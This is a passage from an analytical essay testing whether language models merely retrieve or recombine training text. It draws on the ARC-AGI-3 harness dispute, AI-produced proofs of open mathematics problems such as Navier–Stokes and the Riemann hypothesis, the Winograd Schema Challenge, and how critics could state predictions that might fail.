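### The harness dispute

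A language model can only take in and produce text or other data, so other software has to connect it to a game. This software, called a harness, gives the model the current grid, carries out the action the model outputs, and controls how much of the earlier play stays in the model's input.

ARC Prize originally wanted to keep special harnesses out of its official results, because a person who knows the games can write much of the solution into one. It therefore gave all models the same short prompt and the same basic software. In ARC Prize's own tests, a harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another.

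OpenAI objected in July 2026 that this setup was not neutral. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from only its past moves and brief notes. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping the oldest messages, used compaction, in which the system summarises a long record. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

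These changes gave the model no information about the games, unlike a harness with strategies written into it. ARC Prize evidently agreed, because it tested GPT-6 Astra both ways in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

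Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. That setting should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, so compaction presumably accounts for much of the gain.

The Standard harness gives a fairer comparison between companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. But for testing whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, the adapter seems fairer, since people don't forget their plans after every move.

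The choice hardly matters for the retrieval claim. If that claim were true, Astra should have scored far below 62.7% on unpublished games with unexplained rules, unless it had practised on very similar games. That score is also above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester on the easier set. Practice is a real possibility, because developers could generate games as well as grids, but ARC Prize deliberately made the semi-private games unlike the public ones to make such practice less useful.

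The dispute also weakens the argument that the 0.50% score proves models had merely practised for ARC-AGI-2. The score may have been low partly because the models kept losing track of their earlier reasoning.

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that models would need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. But with the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It invented a compact notation for each game to record positions, rules and plans. The notation resembles code, which was surely common in its training text, but the contents were specific to a game that Astra had to work out by playing.

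The adapter run was still expensive, at $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Whether the goalposts moved

It took five years for a model to do well on ARC-AGI-1, eleven months on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. If a critic replaces his test each time a model passes it, people may suspect that he will never accept any result as evidence against his claim.

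The dates mostly clear Chollet of that charge. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2022, long before o3. When ARC Prize published o3's score, three months before releasing ARC-AGI-2, it said that it had started on a third version with a different format. It let people try some of the third version's games in July 2025, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its January report on the 2025 competition, announced the launch for early 2026. ARC-AGI-2 was not beaten until February 2026. Chollet had also suggested an interactive format in his 2019 paper, as a remedy for puzzles that allowed only right or wrong answers.

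However, the three tests did not all examine the same claim. The first two tested whether a system could infer a new rule from a few examples. The third also required exploration, memory and working out the goal, so a model's failure on it could not show that models are unable to infer rules after all. In Lakatos's terms, the revisions were progressive in that they led to new predictions, but several of those predictions then failed. Chollet's retrieval claim, applied to reasoning models, would have predicted low scores on all three tests.

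Claims about what a high ARC score shows have changed. In 2019 Chollet proposed that a program that solved ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and said it might prove completely wrong, as earlier hopes for chess had. After o3 he wrote that passing ARC "does not equate to achieving AGI", and ARC Prize repeated the point about Astra, noting that the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry, that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet himself had listed, among the test's weaknesses, the lack of evidence that its scores predict anything else.

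ARC Prize describes its target as the remaining gap between AI and people, which is "definitionally a moving target". There will be a next test as long as somebody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for models. Chollet says the series will end, and AGI will have arrived, when finding such tasks becomes impossible. This criterion is usable, but it can only confirm that a gap remains, since repeated failure to find such a task doesn't prove that none exists. Because the tasks are chosen to be hard for models, a low score at launch is partly the result of selection, as it was with Marcus's lists.

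After Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was considering how to test "open-ended innovation". In its March paper, it had described machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" as still well out of reach. That view is close to the known-ideas claim, and testing it requires problems that nobody, including the people who set the test, has already solved.

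## Mathematical problems that nobody had solved

Unlike an ARC puzzle, an open problem in mathematics has no known answer, so a model that solves one can't have copied the solution from its training text. The text probably contains the definitions, theorems and tricks that the solution uses, but a human mathematician would have learned them from the same books. A correct solution is therefore strong evidence against the retrieval claim. It counts against the known-ideas claim only if it also contains a new method.

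A solution can look like better evidence than it is. Somebody may have published the answer in a paper that specialists overlooked, or worked it out in private notes that reached the developer. People may have guided the model to the right approach, or the proof may be wrong. All four possibilities have come up in real cases since October 2025.

### Ten problems that were already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that tracks many of them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more, as The Decoder reported. GPT-5 had found published papers that contained the solutions. On Bloom's website, "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. He called Weil's post "a dramatic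 misrepresentation", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, and Weil took it down.

GPT-5 had found existing papers, which is exactly what the retrieval claim describes. This was useful, since the papers were evidently hard to find, but it was no evidence that the model could solve anything.

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians avoided this difficulty with a challenge called First Proof. They set ten problems from their own research and revealed their solutions only afterwards. This design also lets experts compare a model's method with a human one. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the organisers solved them. The results were mixed, and Scientific American wrote that the challenge highlighted the limitations of AI.

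A new solution may still rely on ideas that were already published. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents results from its model Astra, and at first said that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them. OpenAI also admitted that it had tried other major problems without success, but did not say how many. eWeek argued in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* that the next credible test would be a set of open problems fixed in advance, "where every failure counts".

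### Sixty-eight problems and $300 each

A month later, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presented such a set, made up of 68 problems that Bloom picked from the 652 open ones on his website. He chose those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and included a problem only if a person's solution to it would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

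A model must submit its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It can run code and search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but has no internet access. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, no proof of any of the 68 problems was known in August, and no model tested by the end of October was trained on text from later than June.

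GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the four other models solved none. A Lean check rejects lucky guesses, so a model that could only retrieve should not have solved even two. The 66 failures are very weak evidence about recombination, because specialists had failed on the same problems, often for decades, and a mathematician with 72 hours would almost certainly have solved none of them.

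By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, with many of the solutions coming from a single OpenAI release. Later models may train on the published proofs, so Epoch AI plans to leave the solved problems out when it compares those models.

### Navier–Stokes and a disputed rumour

OpenAI used far more than $300 on its most famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to anyone who can settle whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The main equation is

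∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (which tends to smooth out the motion) and f an outside force, such as stirring. Clay accepts four kinds of answer. Two are proofs that the motion always stays smooth, and two are examples where it breaks down, in which a smooth outside force is allowed.

Most experts leave out the force f. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw that it might offer a way to make the equations break down. One can choose a velocity u that becomes infinite at some moment, then use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it. The hard part is keeping the force smooth, because the terms containing u all become enormous as that moment approaches and have to cancel almost perfectly.

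On 8 September OpenAI announced a breakdown of this kind, in which a vortex spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the work began on 1 September, after staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of Clay's problems. They gave the different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, which are copies of the model that can run code and exchange messages. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution, and passed the most useful findings from each group to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. OpenAI executives told reporters that the work cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math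 solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Even $2 million would pay for more than 6,000 attempts under Epoch AI's limit.

The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. They had spent about a year extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work with the help of several language models, including OpenAI's. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the idea. He argued that almost nobody else was trying the approach with a force, and that a model would not find it in a few days from the problem statement alone. He had also kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and asked whether the model had been trained on them. He said he was not accusing anyone and didn't know whether OpenAI had used his data.

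OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and acknowledged that their Euler result came first. It said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that OpenAI later said an internal investigation had shown that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. Outsiders cannot check this claim without access to the training data.

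The dispute matters more for credit than for the retrieval claim. Buckmaster and Alpöge did not claim to have solved the full problem. The closest result they mentioned was for a version with weaker viscosity, and they had not finished checking it. OpenAI also points out that its Euler result involves no outside force, unlike Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Even if the model had trained on every draft, it would have had to go well beyond them. But the dispute makes it harder to say who had the idea of using a force. Clay's statement of the problem mentions that option, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published on it, and OpenAI's staff assigned it to some of the agents.

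### What a Lean certificate covers

OpenAI also released a Lean version of its Navier–Stokes proof. This protects well against false steps, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement in the Lean file is the problem people care about. The Lean version may also differ from the written one, as a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported in October for the Navier–Stokes proof. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by an argument that doesn't match the paper. OpenAI answered that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

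The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", and promised not to rush its review. Under its rules, a solution must have been in print for at least two years and be generally accepted before the institute considers awarding a prize. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a breakdown without any outside force. As of 22 November, nobody else could fully check the paper because Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet released a data file needed for a key step.

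On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once, all produced by an unreleased model that had been given about 4,000 open problems with simple prompts. If each manuscript covers one problem, there are claimed solutions for roughly 18% of them. That rate can't be compared with Astra's 3% on Bloom's set, because the model, budget and difficulty all differed. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors, and mathematicians soon reported that some of the manuscripts' proofs were wrong.

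Readers also complained that the manuscripts were badly written and in no useful order. The mathematical statistician Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls calling the release "arguably the most earth-shattering event in the entire history of mathematics". Both reactions may be fair. Even if half the manuscripts were worthless, the other half would still contain hundreds of previously unpublished solutions, which the strict retrieval claim can't explain.

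### Points one unit apart

The known-ideas claim can explain all of this if the solutions only use familiar methods. To check, we have to examine a proof, and OpenAI's May 2026 result on the unit distance problem is a good one to start with. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points lie in a plane. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain but mathematically deep.

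A square grid can contain many pairs of points one unit apart. If one grid point is a steps across and b steps up from another, the distance between them is √(a² + b²), and some distances occur in many directions. Since 5 = 1² + 2², each point has eight others at distance √5, arranged like a knight's moves in chess. It has 16 at distance √65 and 32 at distance √1,105. If we shrink the grid until √1,105 becomes one unit, every point far enough from the edge has 32 others one unit away, so a large grid of n points has about 16n pairs one unit apart.

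The numbers double because 65 is 5 × 13 and 1,105 is 5 × 13 × 17, so each has one more prime factor than the last. In the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi with a and b whole numbers and i² = −1, the primes 5, 13 and 17 each split into two factors. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Each additional prime that splits this way doubles the number of directions but makes the steps longer, so the grid has to be larger. The best balance gives about n to the power 1 + c/log log n pairs, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so a counterexample needs at least n¹⁺ᵟ pairs for some fixed δ > 0 and arbitrarily large n.

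OpenAI's model achieved this by replacing the Gaussian integers with larger number systems. As the degree d of the system increases (it is 2 for the Gaussian integers), the same few small primes split into more factors. The number of unit steps then grows roughly like Aᵈ and the number of points like Bᵈ, for some constants A and B above 1. With n = Bᵈ points, Aᵈ equals n to the power log A / log B, and this exponent doesn't shrink as n grows, as the counterexample requires. The argument also requires infinitely many suitable number systems, which number theorists have known how to construct since work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich in the 1960s.

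All the main ingredients were therefore known, including the link between grids and the Gaussian integers. The new step was to apply these larger number systems to a question about points in a plane. According to Quanta Magazine, nobody had successfully applied this branch of mathematics to the problem before, and within days people used related techniques to solve other important problems. Mathematicians including Noga Alon, Melanie Wood and Bloom wrote remarks supporting the disproof.

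A critic can call this result a combination of known ideas, and in Boden's terms it probably is one, though a very good one. The result contradicts the retrieval claim, because no close match existed, but it is consistent with the known-ideas claim as long as applying an old tool where nobody had thought to use it doesn't count as a new idea.

OpenAI's work on another of Clay's problems fits the known-ideas claim even better. Yang–Mills theory underlies much of particle physics, and solving the problem requires proving that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the first part, and on 10 November a committee of five physicists that OpenAI had convened said it was satisfied. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning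 fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except that it was very complicated. He thinks "ten Balabans" would have finished it by the 1990s.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis may turn out to be a harder case for the known-ideas claim. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the distribution of prime numbers to the zeros of a certain function and conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on one line. If he was right, the primes stay as close as possible to their predicted average.

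In August 2026 Claude improved an older partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, about how many of the zeros lie on the critical line. It tried 650 ideas that didn't work, while the staff at Anthropic offered little more than encouragement. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that there was "no pathway for any of these approaches" to prove the hypothesis itself. Anthropic described the result as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas, and someone who thinks that models only recombine known ideas might have described it the same way.

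On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no readable proof. His attempt at a written version was more than 250,000 pages long, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

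In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof after about a day of checking. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as already stated in Lean's shared library, a statement experts had vetted earlier. Several independent programs then checked the proof, and two of these programs have been formally proven not to accept a false proof. An error is still conceivable but no longer a plausible objection.

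It is much less clear whether the proof contains a new idea. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a post by thezvi, reprints part of a note in which Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov worked on a simpler version of the hypothesis, where the task is to bound the number N of points on a curve in a finite number system. He constructed a function of degree D that is zero m times over at each of the N points. Such a function has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so N can't exceed D/m.

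Repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, because detecting them involves differentiation and nobody can differentiate a whole number. Alpöge writes that he wanted to combine two different ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting. The proof imitates the repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. For counting primes up to X, the chain has about √X links. Claude suggested this length, which Alpöge says will make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

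Stepanov's argument and theta lifts were already known, and Alpöge chose the direction, but Claude supplied at least one step that astonished him. This isn't enough to decide whether Claude only recombined its training text. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he also admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert on the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

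### Correct but not explained

Mathematicians who accept the proof disagree about its value. Maynard put the chance that it is correct at 98% or 99% and thinks it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called the release "garbled", and Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its discoverer didn't fully understand.

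In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), was more welcoming. He tells his students that understanding is the goal, and he doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill and how much reflects better models and more computing power. But he defended Alpöge by borrowing the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In this image, Alpöge found the book that contains the proof and took it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense.

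The retrieval claim is about a model's training text, which people wrote and which did not contain this proof. A library of every possible book would contain it, but almost all of those books would be gibberish, so finding the right one would be as hard as writing it.

These critics complain that nobody can yet explain Claude's proof, but none of them says that Claude found it in its training text. How clear a proof is doesn't show whether its method is new. An unreadable proof may contain a new method that nobody has noticed, and the Lean and Mathlib communities expect that this one does, since they look forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof".

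Others deny that models have shown the kind of creativity they consider most important. Idrissi (2026) says in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that he uses language models to look for proofs and is happy for one to suggest the key idea. But in his own use he has not seen much evidence of sustained theory-building, which for him involves more than solving problems. He values creating concepts and explaining why something is true. A critic who holds this view is claiming much less than one who says that models only recombine their training text, and accepts that models can do much of what earns a mathematician a good job.

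### What would count as a new idea

In March, eight months before Alpöge's announcement, UCLA mathematician Terence Tao said mathematicians were "pretty sure" that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A new type of mathematics would refute the known-ideas claim, but a new connection would not, at least if the claim allows every new combination of learned methods.

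The table shows how different findings about a correct proof would affect the two claims.

| What specialists find in the proof | Retrieval claim | Known-ideas claim |
|---|---|---|
| The same proof in an older publication | Supported | Not tested |
| A published method, carried further than anyone had managed | Contradicted, unless a close match exists | Consistent |
| Tools from separate fields, joined for the first time | Contradicted | Consistent |
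| A step without precedent that only helps with this problem | Contradicted | In doubt |
| A method without precedent that others then use elsewhere | Contradicted | Contradicted |

Weil's ten Erdős problems belong in the top row, the Yang–Mills proof in the second, and the unit distance disproof in the third. The Riemann proof can't be placed in a row until someone has explained it.

Specialists will often disagree about whether a proof is new or a recombination, because almost any idea looks like a combination once we know its history. Évariste Galois's theory of equations, a standard example of a new kind of mathematics, grew out of Joseph-Louis Lagrange's work on rearranging the solutions of an equation. If critics count that as new but call a similar step by a model "recombination", they are judging the author instead of the idea. To guard against this, researchers could rewrite proofs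 by people and by models in the same style, hide who found them, and ask specialists to trace each step to its earliest source. The human proofs would show how often people's work counts as new by the same standard.

Human guidance also makes these results harder to interpret. If the crucial idea in the Riemann proof turns out to be Alpöge's, the proof is not evidence against the known-ideas claim, however original the idea is. Researchers would need the full record of his exchanges with Claude to find out whose idea it was. The Navier–Stokes agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, so the origin of an idea may be hard to find even in a complete record.

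Witten has suggested that known ideas might not be enough to solve the second part of the Yang–Mills problem. He believes that mathematicians have nothing like Balaban's work to build on there, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a model soon solved that part without human guidance, that would be good evidence against the known-ideas claim, unless specialists then found that the tools had already been available.

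### Models that have read only old books

Another way to avoid arguments about novelty is to test a model on a discovery that everybody already accepts as new. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Historians know what was available to Einstein, so the judgment of whether the idea was new would be the same whether a person or a model had found it.

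The test is hard to run well. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a model trained on it might fail only because it was too weak. Later knowledge can also leak in through wrongly dated scans or modern introductions to old books. Researchers may also give away the hardest part of the answer in the prompt, for example by asking how gravity could be a property of curved space.

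In April 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. They gave it a much more modest test than relativity. It had to write programs in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991, after seeing a few examples in the prompt. It solved only a small share of the problems, and most of its solutions were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case it was given the code for a cipher that shifts each letter forwards, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The model had never read about computers, so it can't have retrieved that program. But inverting an example is a small step, and plenty of books before 1931 included subtraction.

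## What the cases share, and how to write a prediction that can fail

Except in the test with old books, researchers rarely decided in advance what a success would show. The table compares the eight cases, and its fourth column shows whether a critic had said beforehand what models would not do.

| Case | Version at risk | What it ruled out | Stated in advance by a critic? | What happened | Critics' reply, made or available |
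|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus paper | No-meaning claim, in the part about behaviour | A text-only model that can complete "three plus five equals" | Yes, Bender and Koller | GPT-3 could add | "Stochastic parrot" is a description, not a hypothesis |
| Searches of training text | Copying claim | Output in which most long sequences are new | No | Most 10-grams were new, though models can recite some books | Models parrot shorter spans |
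| Skill-Mix | Retrieval claim | Success with combinations absent from the training text | No | GPT-4 managed some six-skill combinations | The skills themselves were familiar |
| Disguised planning | Retrieval claim | Valid plans for problems in unfamiliar words | Yes, Kambhampati's group | Most ordinary models failed, and the best reasoning models kept most of their score | Reasoning models are a new kind of system |
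| Othello-GPT | Word-statistics and retrieval claims | Correct moves after an edit to the internal board alone | No | The edits worked, but models of taxi routes gave mixed results | Probes prove little, and a move expresses no intention |
| Lists of failures | Word-statistics claim, loosely | Nothing definite, except in LeCun's example of the table | Yes, LeCun | Later models answered most of the published questions | The answers may have leaked, and the underlying fault remains |
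| ARC | Retrieval claim, applied to methods | High scores on puzzles with new rules | Yes, Chollet | o3 did well in 2024, and later models did well on the harder versions | o3 was a real advance, but base models still only retrieve |
| Open mathematics | Retrieval and known-ideas claims | Unpublished solutions, and new methods | Mostly no | Many unpublished solutions, but no agreed new method | The methods were known, or nobody can explain them yet |

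In four cases a critic took a definite position, and a few months to a few years later a model did what the critic had doubted models could do. Kambhampati's prediction has held up fairly well for models without reasoning training. These critics look bad in the table because they risked being wrong. Someone who said only that models recombine doesn't have a better record just because they have no failed prediction to explain.

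In the other four cases, researchers testing the claim mostly had to write the prediction themselves. Critics could then say, often fairly, that they had never held the version of the claim that failed. Mitchell, for instance, doesn't claim that models write in long stored passages.

### Four responses to a failed prediction

When a prediction fails, a critic may be right, depending on the case, to accept the failure, blame the test, narrow the claim to pretraining, or say that the claim was never empirical.

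Chollet came closest to admitting that a prediction had failed when he called o3's score a genuine breakthrough. This is the right response if the test was fair, but a critic can also concede too early. Anyone who gave up the retrieval claim in October 2025 because GPT-5 had "solved" ten Erdős problems would have been mistaken, because GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. When a prediction does fail, a critic only has to give up the version of the claim that implied it. GPT-3's sums refuted a statement about arithmetic but had no bearing on the known-ideas claim.

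A critic can legitimately blame a test if they can name a fault that somebody could correct before running it again. Defenders of language models did this when they pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in Apple's test were impossible, and other researchers then repeated the test without them. The objection that the answers must have leaked into the training text is equally legitimate if the critic agrees to a rerun with new questions. But a critic who would have cited a low score on a test can't dismiss a high score by calling the test too narrow.

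The original papers give some basis for limiting the claim to models that have only been pretrained, since Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. In *polly wants a better argument*, the blogger segyges grants that the argument may have been meant narrowly, but objects that people have never used it that way and still use it to dismiss all large language models. It seems fair for a critic to narrow the claim, provided they stop applying it to ChatGPT and similar products, which have all had post-training. They should also use the narrowed claim to predict something, as Chollet does about base models and ARC. The prediction about "three plus five" fails even under the narrowed claim, because GPT-3 had only been pretrained.

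Bender herself has not narrowed her claim. Her slides for a February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender, 2026), repeat the octopus argument unchanged. In an El País interview that month, *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she said that language models only manipulate form. In November she told El Español (*Emily Bender, experta en IA*, 2026) that companies have hired people to write dialogues and possible answers for the models. She used this to explain why the output sounds human, but she did not limit her claim to models without such training, and she repeated that there is no mind behind the text.

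Her main response is that the claim was never empirical. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) write that even the most flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system "intelligent". This is a legitimate position about what a word means, and no benchmark can refute it. But anyone who holds it can't use benchmarks as evidence at all, including the ones that models fail. They also warn that human-like language oversells a system that is "likely to under-deliver". That is a forecast about performance, so anyone who makes it needs to specify the system, the task, and the promise that the system will fall short of.

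### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The people who design a test sometimes reject its result, as critics do. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a reading test that he thought a machine could pass only by using common sense. Two years later he set it out in full in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, written with Morgenstern and Ernest Davis, who would later collect GPT-3's mistakes with Marcus. In one example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase "because it's too big", and the machine must say which of the two is too big. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "small" replaces "big". Such a pair is called a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the sentence about councilmen and demonstrators that Arora and Goyal later borrowed. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random, so any trick that ignores the changed word,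 such as always choosing the nearer noun, is right half the time on average.

Levesque and his colleagues also tried to rule out tricks that use the changed word. They rejected a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic. They rejected another in which a racecar passes a school bus because it was going so "fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. They replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They wanted "Google-proof" questions, which no obvious statistical test on a large collection of text would reliably answer. The challenge therefore tests the word-statistics claim, although they proposed it before language models worked well.

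To pass, a program had to do about as well as people, presumably close to 100%. The proposal is much less clear about what a pass would mean. The strongest claim Levesque and colleagues described was that anything that passes is very probably thinking in the full sense. They preferred the weaker claim that it is behaving in a way we would say shows thinking in people. They expected a program to need common-sense knowledge about space, time, emotions and much else. If statistical methods worked better, they wrote, "so be it", but they also thought that using statistics alone would be against the spirit of the test. A reader could therefore use the same paper to argue that a statistical system that passed was thinking, was only behaving as if it were, or went against the spirit of the test.

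For several years, systems did too poorly for the question to arise. According to New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the best entry in the only contest, in 2016, got 58%, so nobody won a prize and there was no second round. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that in May 2019 a system based on a pretrained language model got 72.5% of a standard set of 273 sentences right. By November another had reached 90.1%, while people get about 95%.

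Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who wrote the 2012 proposal with one other person, wrote the 2022 paper with Marcus and two others. The five concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, but was not an adequate test of common-sense reasoning.

Some of their reasons are specific faults in the test. Other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by simple association. In one of them, a tree falls through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs much more often than trees. This flaw explains little of the 90.1% score, which is 246 correct answers. Even if the system got all 37 of those sentences right, it also got 209 of the other 236, or 89%.

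Training on similar sentences is a better explanation. The system that scored 90.1% was trained on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 sentences that crowd workers wrote in imitation of Winograd's. Kocijan and colleagues say there is no point in training a program specifically for the challenge, but the 2012 rules didn't forbid it. They cite a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, who tightened the scoring, changed the training and the form of the task, and found that the models' scores dropped significantly. This is a good way to show that a test is flawed, because the researchers corrected the suspected faults and tested again. But Elazar's study covered only models trained this way, and the 2022 paper acknowledges that the study's findings don't apply to later models that did well without such training.

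Their most general reason is that a machine may find the right answer without common sense, by a method people don't use. That is equally true of any other test. They suggest that longer tasks with free-form answers might work better, but admit that if they had required explanations from the start, they would probably now be writing about how hard explanations are to mark.

People raised these doubts before any system had passed the test. Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in a 2011 email that clever engineers would find brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. At a conference in 2012, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked whether a pass alone would convince the proposers that a system was intelligent. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) agrees that a system could exploit weaknesses in the test without human-level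 intelligence, and compares this with the Turing test.

Boutilier asked the right question, because the answer changes how much a pass means. Suppose that in 2012 somebody thought a machine with common sense had a 95% chance of passing, and a machine without it 5%. A pass would favour common sense by 19 to 1. If practice on thousands of similar sentences gives a machine without common sense a 60% chance, a pass favours common sense by only about 1.6 to 1. A failure would still be strong evidence against common sense, at 8 to 1 (0.40/0.05). So somebody can consistently hold that failing the challenge means a lot and passing it means little. But as with leaked exam questions, the allowance for practice is fair only if somebody makes it before the test.

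The proposers could have written in 2012 that a score of 90% on unpublished sentences would show the common sense needed to interpret pronouns if the system had not practiced on similar sentences, but only that it had learned the task if it had. That would have settled in advance what the result meant for the claim under test, though people could still have argued about intelligence.

### The parts of a testable prediction

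Bender's February slides list questions for sceptical consumers of AI, including how the task was defined, whether the input contains enough information for an accurate answer, and how the system was checked. A critic who wants to test the parrot claim can start by answering the same questions, then add a few more details to get a prediction that could fail.

The example below turns "it only recombines its training text" into a prediction about the known-ideas claim. The retrieval claim would be easier to test, but several of the cases already count against it, so we would learn less from a new test. The numbers and dates are illustrative.

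| Part | Wording | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the claim | The model can combine published methods but cannot produce a new one | Switching to another version after a loss |
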